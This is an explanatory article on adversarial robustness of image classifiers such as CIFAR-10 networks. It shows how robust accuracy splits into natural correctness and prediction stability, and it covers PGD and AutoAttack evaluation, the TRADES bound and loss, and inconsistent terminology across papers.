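# Splitting adversarial robust accuracy into correct classification and prediction stability

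## Robust accuracy and the two ways to fail it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving the right answer when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Image-recognition networks mostly lack it. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. As an example of an error that could matter, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, describe an autonomous car that mistakes a slightly defaced stop sign for a yield sign. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the weakness more than a decade ago, and judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

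Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under any small change an attacker makes. To count, a prediction must be right to begin with and stay the same under attack. Splitting robust accuracy into correct classification and prediction stability can show which of the two a classifier lacks, which a single percentage does not.

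### Classifiers, norm balls and the worst case

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs used in much of this research, the list has ten labels, including cat, dog, truck and airplane. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values at every pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The classifier's natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs it labels correctly. Many papers call this clean or standard accuracy.

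An adversarial example is an altered input that looks the same as the original but is misclassified. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note that "imperceptible similarity" is hard to define, and they follow the common practice of limiting the distance from the original instead. All inputs within a distance epsilon of a given input make up its norm ball, where a norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change.

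The most common choice for CIFAR-10, as Salvatore and colleagues note, is the l-infinity norm with epsilon equal to 8/255. This norm measures the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels, or about 3 percent of the range. An attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, moving each up or down by as much as eight levels. The ball of allowed images only approximates similarity, because a slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can lie far outside it.

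Robust accuracy is then the probability that the classifier gives the true label at every point of the ball:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an input with true label $y$, $x'$ any point of the ball around $x$, and $p$ the choice of norm. On a test set, the probability is the share of inputs that meet the condition. Because the condition must hold for every $x'$ in the ball, a single misclassified point is enough for the input to count as a failure. Accuracy under random noise of the same size can therefore be much higher. The original input also lies in its own ball, at distance zero, so robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, as *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on tree-based classifiers, also notes.

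Testers can't check the definition by trying every image in the ball around a photograph, so they have to search for one that the model misclassifies. Even if an attacker sticks to whole brightness levels, each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values. The ball therefore holds up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 3,800 digits.

### How an attack searches the ball

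Attacks usually guide the search with the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity used to train the network. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit. A fixed rule, the softmax function, turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the average loss, whereas an attack changes the picture to raise the loss and leaves the weights as they are.

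Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack of this kind. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 numbers. For each number, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
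3. Move every number by the same fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Put any number that has left the ball back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and after a set number of rounds look at the label.

A red value of 100 in the original photograph may range from 92 to 108 during the attack. If the random start puts it at 105, each step is two levels, and a higher value keeps increasing the loss, the first step moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The other 3,071 numbers in the image are updated at the same time. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels during training, inside a ball of radius eight levels, and 20 such steps for their hardest test.

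PGD can show that an input is not robust by finding a misclassified point inside the ball, but it can't show that an input is robust, because it may miss such a point. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify the standard attack's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss as causes of these misses. A fixed step size may suit one network and not another. With cross-entropy loss, when the network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

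A developer can make a network look robust without making it any safer. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change any predicted label, since the highest logit stays the highest. But it pushes the probabilities towards zero and one, which can stall PGD, so the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of these tries to increase the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries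 random changes to the input and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the network.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because two attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs. The settings are the same for every network, so a researcher cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), papers on robust networks now generally report both natural accuracy and accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack.

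### Training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a min-max problem. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The outer problem is to find weights that minimise the average of these highest losses. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each new batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

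They illustrate the difficulty with a drawing in which squares represent the balls around the data points. A straight line may separate the points of two classes perfectly and still cut through some of the squares. Any part of a square on the wrong side of the line contains adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend much more, so they expect robust classification to need larger networks than ordinary classification does.

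The inner problem gives one loss value per image, which can be high because the network already misclassifies the unaltered image or because the perturbation changes a correct prediction. Plain adversarial training reduces the same loss in either case, whereas TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has a separate term for stability.

### The same score from different failures

Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same 10,000 photographs. A labels 6,000 of the unaltered photographs correctly, and an attack changes its prediction on 1,000 of those. B labels 9,000 correctly, and an attack changes its prediction on 4,000 of those. Each still labels 5,000 photographs correctly under attack, so both have a robust accuracy of 50 percent.

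Users and developers would treat A and B differently. Four fifths of A's failures happen without an attacker, so users encounter them in ordinary use. Stabilizing A's correct predictions could make it robust on at most 1,000 more photographs, so its developers would probably do better to look for more training data or try a larger network. B classifies well, but its predictions are fragile. Its developers could make it robust on up to 4,000 more photographs by moving the decision boundary away from images it already classifies correctly, for example by putting more weight on stability during training. Researchers disagree about whether this can be done without making B less accurate.

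Not all definitions of an adversarial example separate these failures. Croce and Hein start from a correctly classified input, so their adversarial examples always change the prediction. Salvatore and colleagues require only that the predicted label differ from the true one somewhere in the ball, so a photograph that the network already misclassifies qualifies without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is the same under both definitions, but the attack success rate differs. For classifier A, it would be 17 percent if measured over correctly classified photographs and 50 percent if measured over all photographs.

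Stability has no value by itself, either. A classifier that returns "cat" for every photograph is useless, even though no attack can change its answer. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes, so this classifier's natural and robust accuracy would both be 10 percent, and all its errors would be ordinary misclassifications. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) uses such a constant classifier to explain why robustness must require a correct prediction as well as a stable one. Wang and colleagues, who use "robustness" for stability alone, had already observed that only a constant classifier is stable around every possible input. They called the combination of accuracy and stability "astuteness".

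When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class, even though ordinary training could have made them accurate. Someone who measured only how often an attack changed the prediction would have considered this a complete success.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed reporting perturbation stability, the share of all inputs whose prediction no perturbation in the ball can change. They pointed out that the robust inputs are exactly those that are both correct and stable. They also suggested that researchers who develop a new form of adversarial training could check whether it reduces natural error, improves stability, or does both.

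Several kinds of evidence bear on that question, and they differ in strength. How the failures add up follows from the definitions alone. Theorems and constructed examples address whether correctness and stability have to conflict. Measurements of stability depend on attacks, so they miss any instability the attacks fail to find. In controlled experiments, researchers vary one thing, such as the width of a network or the weight on stability, and record which part of robust accuracy changes. Training logs and the published scores of finished models cover far more networks, but those networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in their results.

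## The exact decomposition and its variants

Wu and colleagues write the relation between robustness, correctness and stability as an equation between sets of inputs. Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, and the norm ball $B(x,\epsilon)$ around $x$. The sets are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Correct} &= \{x : f(x) = y\} \\
\text{Stable} &= \{x : f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x,\epsilon)\} \\
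\text{Robust} &= \{x : f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x,\epsilon)\}
\end{aligned}
$$

and the equation is

$$\text{Robust} = \text{Correct} \cap \text{Stable}.$$

The true label $y$ plays no part in the definition of the stable set, so a wrong prediction can be stable too.

Suppose first that $x$ is robust, so $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in the ball. The ball contains $x$ itself, so $f(x) = y$ and the prediction is correct. Every $x'$ in the ball therefore gets the same label as $x$, so the prediction is also stable. Conversely, suppose that $x$ is correct and stable. For every $x'$ in the ball, $f(x') = f(x)$ by stability and $f(x) = y$ by correctness, so $f(x') = y$ and $x$ is robust.

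The argument involves no approximation. It works for any number of labels, any norm and any radius, and for decision trees as well as neural networks.

### Four kinds of input

Every input is either correct or wrong, and either stable or unstable. Suppose that a classifier, tested on 1,000 images, gives these counts:

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 550 | 300 | 850 |
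| Wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

Its natural accuracy is 85 percent, its stability is 61 percent, and its robust accuracy is 55 percent.

The 300 correct but unstable images make up the boundary error, which is 30 percent of the test set. The 60 wrong but stable images are stable errors, such as a truck that the network classifies as an airplane at every point of the ball. The other 90 images are wrong and unstable, so some perturbation changes their wrong label. With only two labels, that change would correct the prediction, but with ten, it may just change a truck's label from "airplane" to "cat". The image isn't robust in either case, because the network already misclassifies the original.

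Write $A$ for natural accuracy, $S$ for stability and $R$ for robust accuracy. Anyone who knows these three numbers can fill in the whole table:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $R$ | $A - R$ |
| Wrong | $S - R$ | $1 - A - S + R$ |

Many papers report only $A$ and $R$. These determine the upper row but not how the wrong predictions divide between stable and unstable, so stability could be anywhere from $R$ to $R + (1 - A)$, or from 55 to 70 percent in the example.

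### Adding up the failures

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error and boundary error:

$$1 - R = (1 - A) + (A - R)$$

In the example, 45 percent is 15 percent plus 30 percent. The sum is exact because every image that isn't robust falls under exactly one of the two headings. Either the network gets the original wrong, or it gets the original right and some perturbation changes the prediction.

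The decomposition is stated for two labels, +1 and −1, and a network that outputs a single score whose sign is the prediction. The decision boundary is where the score equals zero. Boundary error is the probability that an input lies on the correct side of the boundary but within epsilon of it. With more than two labels, a single score is not enough, but the decomposition still holds.

One of their examples shows how differently the two terms can behave. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches at the end of every stretch of length epsilon. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but each input lies within epsilon of a switch, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100 percent. A classifier that always answers "+1" has a natural error of 50 percent, no boundary error, and a robust error of 50 percent. People who attack photographs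 try to keep epsilon small enough that the true label doesn't change within that distance, as it does in this example.

Robust error can also be calculated from natural error and instability, the share of all inputs that are unstable:

$$1 - R = (1 - A) + (1 - S) - \Pr(\text{wrong and unstable})$$

In the example, 15 percent plus 39 percent is 54 percent. This sum counts twice the 90 images that are both wrong and unstable, so subtracting 9 percent gives the correct robust error of 45 percent. If the size of the overlap is unknown, leaving out the last term still gives an upper bound of 54 percent.

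The 90 images can also go entirely under instability, which leaves only the stable errors to add:

$$1 - R = (1 - S) + (S - R)$$

The 45 percent robust error is now the sum of 39 percent from unstable predictions and 6 percent from predictions that are stable but wrong. This decomposition and that of Zhang and colleagues are both exact, but they give different impressions of the same network. Boundary error accounts for two thirds of the failures in theirs, while instability accounts for 87 percent in this one. A claim about how much of a network's robust error comes from instability therefore means little unless the author states which term includes the images that are both wrong and unstable.

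A developer would have to both correct and stabilize the predictions on those 90 images for them to count toward robust accuracy. Stabilizing every prediction without changing any predicted label on the original images would raise robust accuracy from 55 to 85 percent, while correcting every predicted label without changing which images are stable would raise it only to 61 percent.

### Multiplying, and why the obvious product is wrong

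Robust accuracy is also a product:

$$R = A \times \Pr(\text{stable} \mid \text{correct})$$

The second factor is stability among correct predictions, which is 550 out of 850, or 64.7 percent. Multiplying it by the first factor, 85 percent, gives 55 percent. The attack success rate on correctly classified images is one minus the second factor, or 35.3 percent.

Stability among correct predictions can fall without any prediction becoming less stable. Suppose the only effect of retraining the network is that it now labels the 90 wrong and unstable images correctly when they are unperturbed. Natural accuracy rises from 85 to 94 percent, while stability stays at 61 percent and robust accuracy at 55 percent. The attack success rate also rises, from 35.3 to 41.5 percent, and boundary error rises from 30 to 39 percent, because 90 more unstable images now count as correct. Someone who followed only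 those two figures would think the network had become more fragile. Stability over all inputs avoids this problem because it counts every input, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

It may seem that multiplying natural accuracy by stability over all inputs should give robust accuracy too. In the example it gives 51.9 percent, about three points too low. The product of two probabilities is the probability of both events only when the events are independent. Independence here would mean that correct and wrong predictions are stable equally often, but in the example 64.7 percent of the correct predictions are stable and only 40 percent of the wrong ones. The size of the mistake follows from these rates:

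$$R - A S = A(1-A)\big[\Pr(\text{stable} \mid \text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{stable} \mid \text{wrong})\big]$$

The simple product of accuracy and stability underestimates robust accuracy when the network's correct predictions are more stable than its mistakes, and overestimates it when they are less stable.

Without knowing how correctness and stability go together, one can still say that

$$\max(0,\ A + S - 1) \ \le\ R \ \le\ \min(A,\ S).$$

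The upper bound holds because every robust input is both correct and stable, so there can't be more robust inputs than correct ones or stable ones. For the lower bound, $A + S$ counts the robust inputs twice, so the share of inputs that are correct, stable or both is $A + S - R$. That share can't exceed one, so $R \ge A + S - 1$.

With 85 percent natural accuracy and 61 percent stability, robust accuracy must lie between 46 and 61 percent. It would be 46 percent if all 150 wrong predictions were stable, and 61 percent if none were. The lower figure is equivalent to the earlier upper bound of 54 percent on robust error.

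The gap between the bounds never exceeds the natural error. For a classifier with 99 percent natural accuracy and the same stability, robust accuracy would lie between 60 and 61 percent. The overlap between correctness and stability therefore matters most for classifiers with high natural error.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The stable set and the robust set correspond to two definitions of an adversarial example that were in use before Wu and colleagues' paper. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the definitions by what the model's label for the perturbed input must differ from. Here $c(x)$ is the true label of $x$, and $c(x')$ is the true label of the perturbed input $x'$.

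| Definition | A perturbed input $x'$ counts as adversarial if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \ne f(x)$ |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \ne c(x)$ |
| Error region | $f(x') \ne c(x')$ |

For each definition, the risk is the probability that the ball around a random input contains such an $x'$. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody write out the prediction-change risk as

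$$\text{Risk}^{\text{PC}} = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\epsilon) : f(x') \ne f(x)\big].$$

If no $x'$ in the ball has $f(x') \ne f(x)$, the classifier gives one label throughout the ball, so stability is one minus prediction-change risk. Corrupted-instance risk uses the condition $f(x') \ne c(x)$ instead. If no point in the ball meets it, every point gets the true label of the original input, so robust accuracy is one minus corrupted-instance risk. In the worked example, prediction-change risk is 39 percent and corrupted-instance risk is 45 percent. The 6-point difference is the share of stable errors.

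Error-region risk depends on the true labels of perturbed inputs, which testers usually don't have. It equals corrupted-instance risk when no perturbation in the ball changes the true label. If the classifier also gets every original input right, all three risks are equal. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for general use because it is the only one that guarantees that $x'$ is misclassified. A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk, but its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks can be large if true labels change within short distances.

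They also describe a stricter definition, which requires the predicted label of $x'$ to differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$, and they subtract natural error from the resulting risk. When no perturbation changes the true label, the difference is exactly boundary error.

To see how much the definitions can differ, Diochnos and colleagues studied a problem in which each input is a string of 100 bits and all strings are equally likely. The true label is a monotone conjunction, which is "yes" if every bit on a certain list is 1 and "no" otherwise. A learning algorithm sees labelled strings and must work out which bits are on the list. The researchers measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker needs to flip, rather than how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of flips.

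One of their algorithms, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list. For each "yes" example, it removes the bits that are 0 in that example. They trained it on 7,232 strings. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is a "yes", so the training set almost never contains one and the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The classifier is still right more than 99.99 percent of the time, because it answers "no" to almost every string and "no" is almost always correct.

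About half the bits of a random string are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to make this classifier answer "yes". The robustness is therefore about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But an attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong can change the true answer to "yes", which makes the classifier's unchanged answer of "no" an error. With 20 bits on the true list, this takes about ten flips, a fifth as many.

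Error-region robustness can also be larger than prediction-change robustness. When the true list had at most eight bits, FIND-S always found it exactly, so no string could fool the classifier and its error-region robustness was infinite. Under the prediction-change definition, a correct list of eight bits has a robustness of only about four flips.

The divergence also depends on the learning algorithm. The other algorithm tested, the Swapping Algorithm, limited its list to eight bits in this setting. With that algorithm, all three measures nearly agreed whenever the true list had 20 bits or more.

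In both experiments the prediction-change and corrupted-instance figures were close, but stability and robust accuracy may not be close for image classifiers. At a given distance, the two risks differ by the share of stable errors, which can't exceed natural error. With long true lists, FIND-S was wrong on fewer than one string in 10,000, so the risks differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For a network that misclassifies 15 percent of its test images, they could differ by as much as 15 points.

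Wu and colleagues named the share of stable inputs and plotted it beside natural and robust accuracy as networks trained. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no metric existed for this share, but prediction-change risk is exactly one minus it, and Diochnos and colleagues had already discussed that risk in 2018 as a definition that many earlier papers used. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had studied the same property for individual inputs in 2017. TRADES also has a regularization term that compares the network's output on an original image with its output on a perturbed one, without using the true label.

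### One name for several quantities

Papers use these names inconsistently, so the formula is a better guide than the name. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of samples for which $f(x) = f(x + \delta)$ under every allowed perturbation $\delta$. This is stability, because the formula doesn't include the true label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) uses the same phrase for a quantity that compares the perturbed prediction with the true label.

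Gerlach and colleagues then define an "adversarial success rate" as one minus the ratio of adversarial accuracy to natural accuracy. Taken literally, this divides stability over all inputs by natural accuracy. For the 1,000 images in the worked example, it gives 28.2 percent, although an attacker changes 35.3 percent of the correct predictions. A constant classifier with 10 percent natural accuracy and perfect stability would have a success rate of minus 900 percent. The formula makes sense only if the numerator of the ratio is robust accuracy. The choice of numerator matters because they search for the perturbation size at which the success rate reaches 10 percent on each dataset.

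Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, report an attack success rate of one minus ADV/STD, where STD is natural accuracy and ADV is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. This is the attack success rate on correct predictions. Their CIFAR-10 results, for attacks limited by straight-line distance, show why it can't stand in for robust accuracy:

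| Training method and network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-18 | 78.87% | 62.37% | 20.92% |
| VNIFGSM, ResNet-50 | 62.17% | 49.17% | 20.91% |

PGD and VNIFGSM are the attacks that generated the training perturbations, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image networks with 18 and 50 layers. The attack success rates are nearly identical, so the networks are about equally stable on the images they classify correctly. Almost all of the 13-point gap in robust accuracy therefore comes from the difference in natural accuracy.

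In another experiment, Wei and colleagues create adversarial images on one network and test them on a different one. They use "robust accuracy" here to mean the share of originally correct images that stay correct. A DenseNet-121 trained with their method scores as high as 94.65 percent on this measure. Its natural accuracy is 82.49 percent, which is the ceiling for robust accuracy over all images. Multiplying the two figures gives about 78 percent, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after this attack. Images created on another network are a much easier test than a direct attack on the DenseNet.

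"Stability" has several meanings as well. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ge, Chau and colleagues use "model stability" to mean a network's ability to keep its predictions on images after added noise or JPEG compression. Such tests don't include a search for the worst-case change, so a prediction can stay the same in them and still be unstable in the worst-case sense.

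Wang, Webb and Rainforth also work with random perturbations and argue that averaging over them suits some uses better than taking the worst case. Their example is networks that read medical images from imperfect scanners. One network might withstand every small perturbation on 80 percent of images but often fail under ordinary noise on the remaining 20 percent. Another that gives the right answer under 95 percent of random perturbations overall could be safer for patients, even if an attacker could fool it on more images.

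"Training stability", by contrast, means that training gives similar results each time. In *FastAT Benchmark*, which compares forms of adversarial training that use less compute, Pan and Yao (2026) train every network three times from different random starting points. With the ELLE method, the CIFAR-10 networks average 32.46 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. With LIET, they average 49.99 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. These deviations measure how much robust accuracy varies between training runs, not how many of a finished network's predictions an attacker can change.

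Learning theorists use "stability" in yet another sense. Mahloujifar and colleagues mention work on how stable a learned classifier is when one of its training examples changes. The perturbation there affects the training data, not the test image.

### What the identity assumes

The proof that a robust input is correctly classified assumes that the ball contains the original input. This holds whenever the ball contains every point up to distance epsilon. But some tests consist only of altered images, such as photographs with added fog. A network might misclassify a clear photograph but classify every foggy version correctly. The photograph would then count as robust, so "robust accuracy" can exceed natural accuracy. Adding the original image to the set of permitted inputs restores the identity.

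The classifier must also be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same label to the same input. Random Spiking, the defence Ge and colleagues propose, replaces some of the network's internal values with random noise during training. They also use the noise at test time, averaging the results of ten runs. Two such averages for the same image can produce different labels. If a tester checks correctness with one set of random values and robustness with another, an image may count as robust but not as correct. The tester can avoid this by fixing the random values or by defining $f(x)$ as the label the network gives most often.

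Finally, every part of the calculation must use the same rule for correctness. Under the usual top-1 rule, the highest-scoring label must be the true one. On datasets with many labels, researchers sometimes use a top-5 rule, which accepts a prediction if the true label is among the five highest-scoring labels. Suppose the true label ranks third on the original image and sixth on some perturbed version, while the highest-scoring label never changes. The prediction is then correct under the top-5 rule and stable under the top-1 rule, but it isn't robust under the top-5 rule.

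Robust error still equals natural error plus boundary error if all three use the top-5 rule and boundary error means that the true label drops out of the top five. The version that defines stability without the true label holds in only one direction. If stability means that the same five labels stay on top throughout the ball, correct and stable inputs are still robust, but some robust inputs are not stable. For example, the fifth label might change from "wolf" to "fox" while the true label, "dog", stays first. When stability ignores the true label, the correct and stable inputs are exactly the robust ones only if the classifier gives a single answer.

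## Training losses built from the two parts

Natural accuracy, stability and robust accuracy are all counts, so gradient descent can't improve them directly. Suppose a small change to a network's weights raises a photograph's score for "cat" from 2.1 to 2.2, while its score for "dog" stays at 3.0. The predicted label is still "dog", so none of the counts change and their gradients are zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that minimising robust error is NP-hard in general, even when epsilon is zero, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every dataset.

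Developers minimise a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, that changes gradually with the model's weights and is high when there are many errors. Splitting robust error in two lets them use one surrogate for correctness and another for stability, and choose how much each contributes to the total loss.

### Which surrogates are safe to minimise

When there are two labels, +1 and −1, a network can output a single score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction. If $y$ is the true label, the product $f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is correct. A surrogate loss $\phi$ turns this product into a penalty. For example, the hinge loss is $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0)$, where $\alpha = f(x)y$. It is 0 for any product of 1 or more, 1 at the decision boundary, and 3 for a product of −2.

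Some inputs are ambiguous, so let $\eta$ be the probability that the true label of a given input is +1. The average penalty for giving that input the score $\alpha$ is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value of $C_\eta$ over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less likely label. The loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta$ is not one half, which means that a score of zero or with the wrong sign always gives a higher $C_\eta$ than the best score.

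With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1, which has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The best score that isn't positive is 0, which has an expected loss of 1, so the gap is 0.6. Predicting −1 instead of +1 also raises the error rate by 0.6, from 20 to 80 percent, so for the hinge loss the gap in expected loss equals the gap in error rate.

The psi-transform describes this relation for other losses. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, take the gap to be $H^- - H$ at $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$, where the wrong sign raises the error rate by $\theta$. The transform $\psi$ is the largest convex function of $\theta$ that never exceeds this gap. For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, and for the exponential loss $\phi(\alpha) = e^{-\alpha}$ the transform is $\psi(\theta) = 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$.

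Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe, who introduced the transform in 2006, used it to turn a bound on surrogate loss into a bound on errors. Let $e^*$ be the lowest natural error any classifier could reach, $L_\phi(f)$ the average surrogate loss of $f$, and $L_\phi^*$ the lowest possible average. Then

$$(1 - A) - e^* \ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(L_\phi(f) - L_\phi^*\big).$$

If a classifier's hinge loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, its natural error is within 2 percentage points of the minimum. With exponential loss, the same 0.02 gap guarantees only that the natural error is within about 20 percentage points of the minimum.

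### The TRADES bound

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues extends this to robust error. It holds for any data distribution, any measurable score function, any weight $\lambda > 0$, and any non-negative calibrated loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-R) - e^* \ &\le\ \psi^{-1}\big(L_\phi(f) - L_\phi^*\big) + (A - R) \\
&\le\ \psi^{-1}\big(L_\phi(f) - L_\phi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \phi\big(\lambda f(x) f(x')\big)
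\end{aligned}
$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. Robust error is natural error plus boundary error, so the left side equals $(1-A) - e^* + (A-R)$.
2. The inequality of Bartlett and colleagues bounds $(1-A) - e^*$, which gives the first line.
3. Boundary error counts inputs that are correct and unstable. Dropping the requirement that they be correct can only increase the count, so boundary error is at most $1 - S$, the share of all inputs that are unstable.
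4. If an input is unstable, some $x'$ in its ball has a score of the opposite sign, so $f(x)f(x')$ is negative. A decreasing loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$ is at least 1 there, and it is never negative elsewhere. Its average is therefore at least the share of unstable inputs.

Step 3 makes the bound include wrong predictions that a perturbation can change (9 percent of the images in the earlier example). Boundary error leaves these out, but the last term of the theorem penalizes them as heavily as unstable correct predictions.

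The bound was fairly close in the one case that Zhang and colleagues measured. They trained a small network with the hinge loss to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using four values of the weight. The right side of the theorem's inequality exceeded the left by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. They call these differences very small, but robust error was itself only about 0.6 percent, so the bound was roughly twice the true figure.

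Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound, provided the loss falls to zero as its argument grows, as all the common losses do. For any excess robust error $\theta$ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a score function and a weight for which the upper bound is exact up to an arbitrarily small amount. So no smaller bound of the same form holds for every distribution and classifier.

The proof uses an unusual worst case in which the data consist of two points. At each point, the true label is at least as likely to be +1 as −1, but the classifier always predicts −1. Its predictions are all stable, so all its excess error is natural error. Since every score is negative, $f(x)f(x')$ is always positive, and a large enough weight brings the stability term close to zero. The theorem shows that the correctness part of the bound can't be improved. It doesn't show how much the stability term overestimates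 the error from instability when a network's predictions change under attack, or guarantee that minimising the bound on photographs will minimise robust error.

### The loss used in training

TRADES replaces the two terms of the bound with averages over the training set. It drops $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and relies on the weight to make up for it. For more than two labels, it uses

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{correctness}} \ +\ \lambda \underbrace{\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)}_{\text{stability}}$$

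where $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, $y$ is the true class, and

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) = \sum_k p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the lists changes its value. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, note that the TRADES paper puts the perturbed image's probabilities first, but its released code uses the order shown here.

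This term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, whether or not the label changes. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "dog" from 0.1 to 0.4, the label stays the same but the penalty is 0.23. If "cat" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "dog" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the label changes but the penalty is only 0.0008. Step 4 of the proof requires a penalty of at least 1 for every changed label, so the theorem doesn't apply to this loss. Zhang and colleagues describe the multiclass version as a heuristic.

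For each training image, PGD searches for the $x'$ that maximises the KL term. It can't start from the original image, because the KL divergence there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero. It first adds a little random noise, then takes ten steps.

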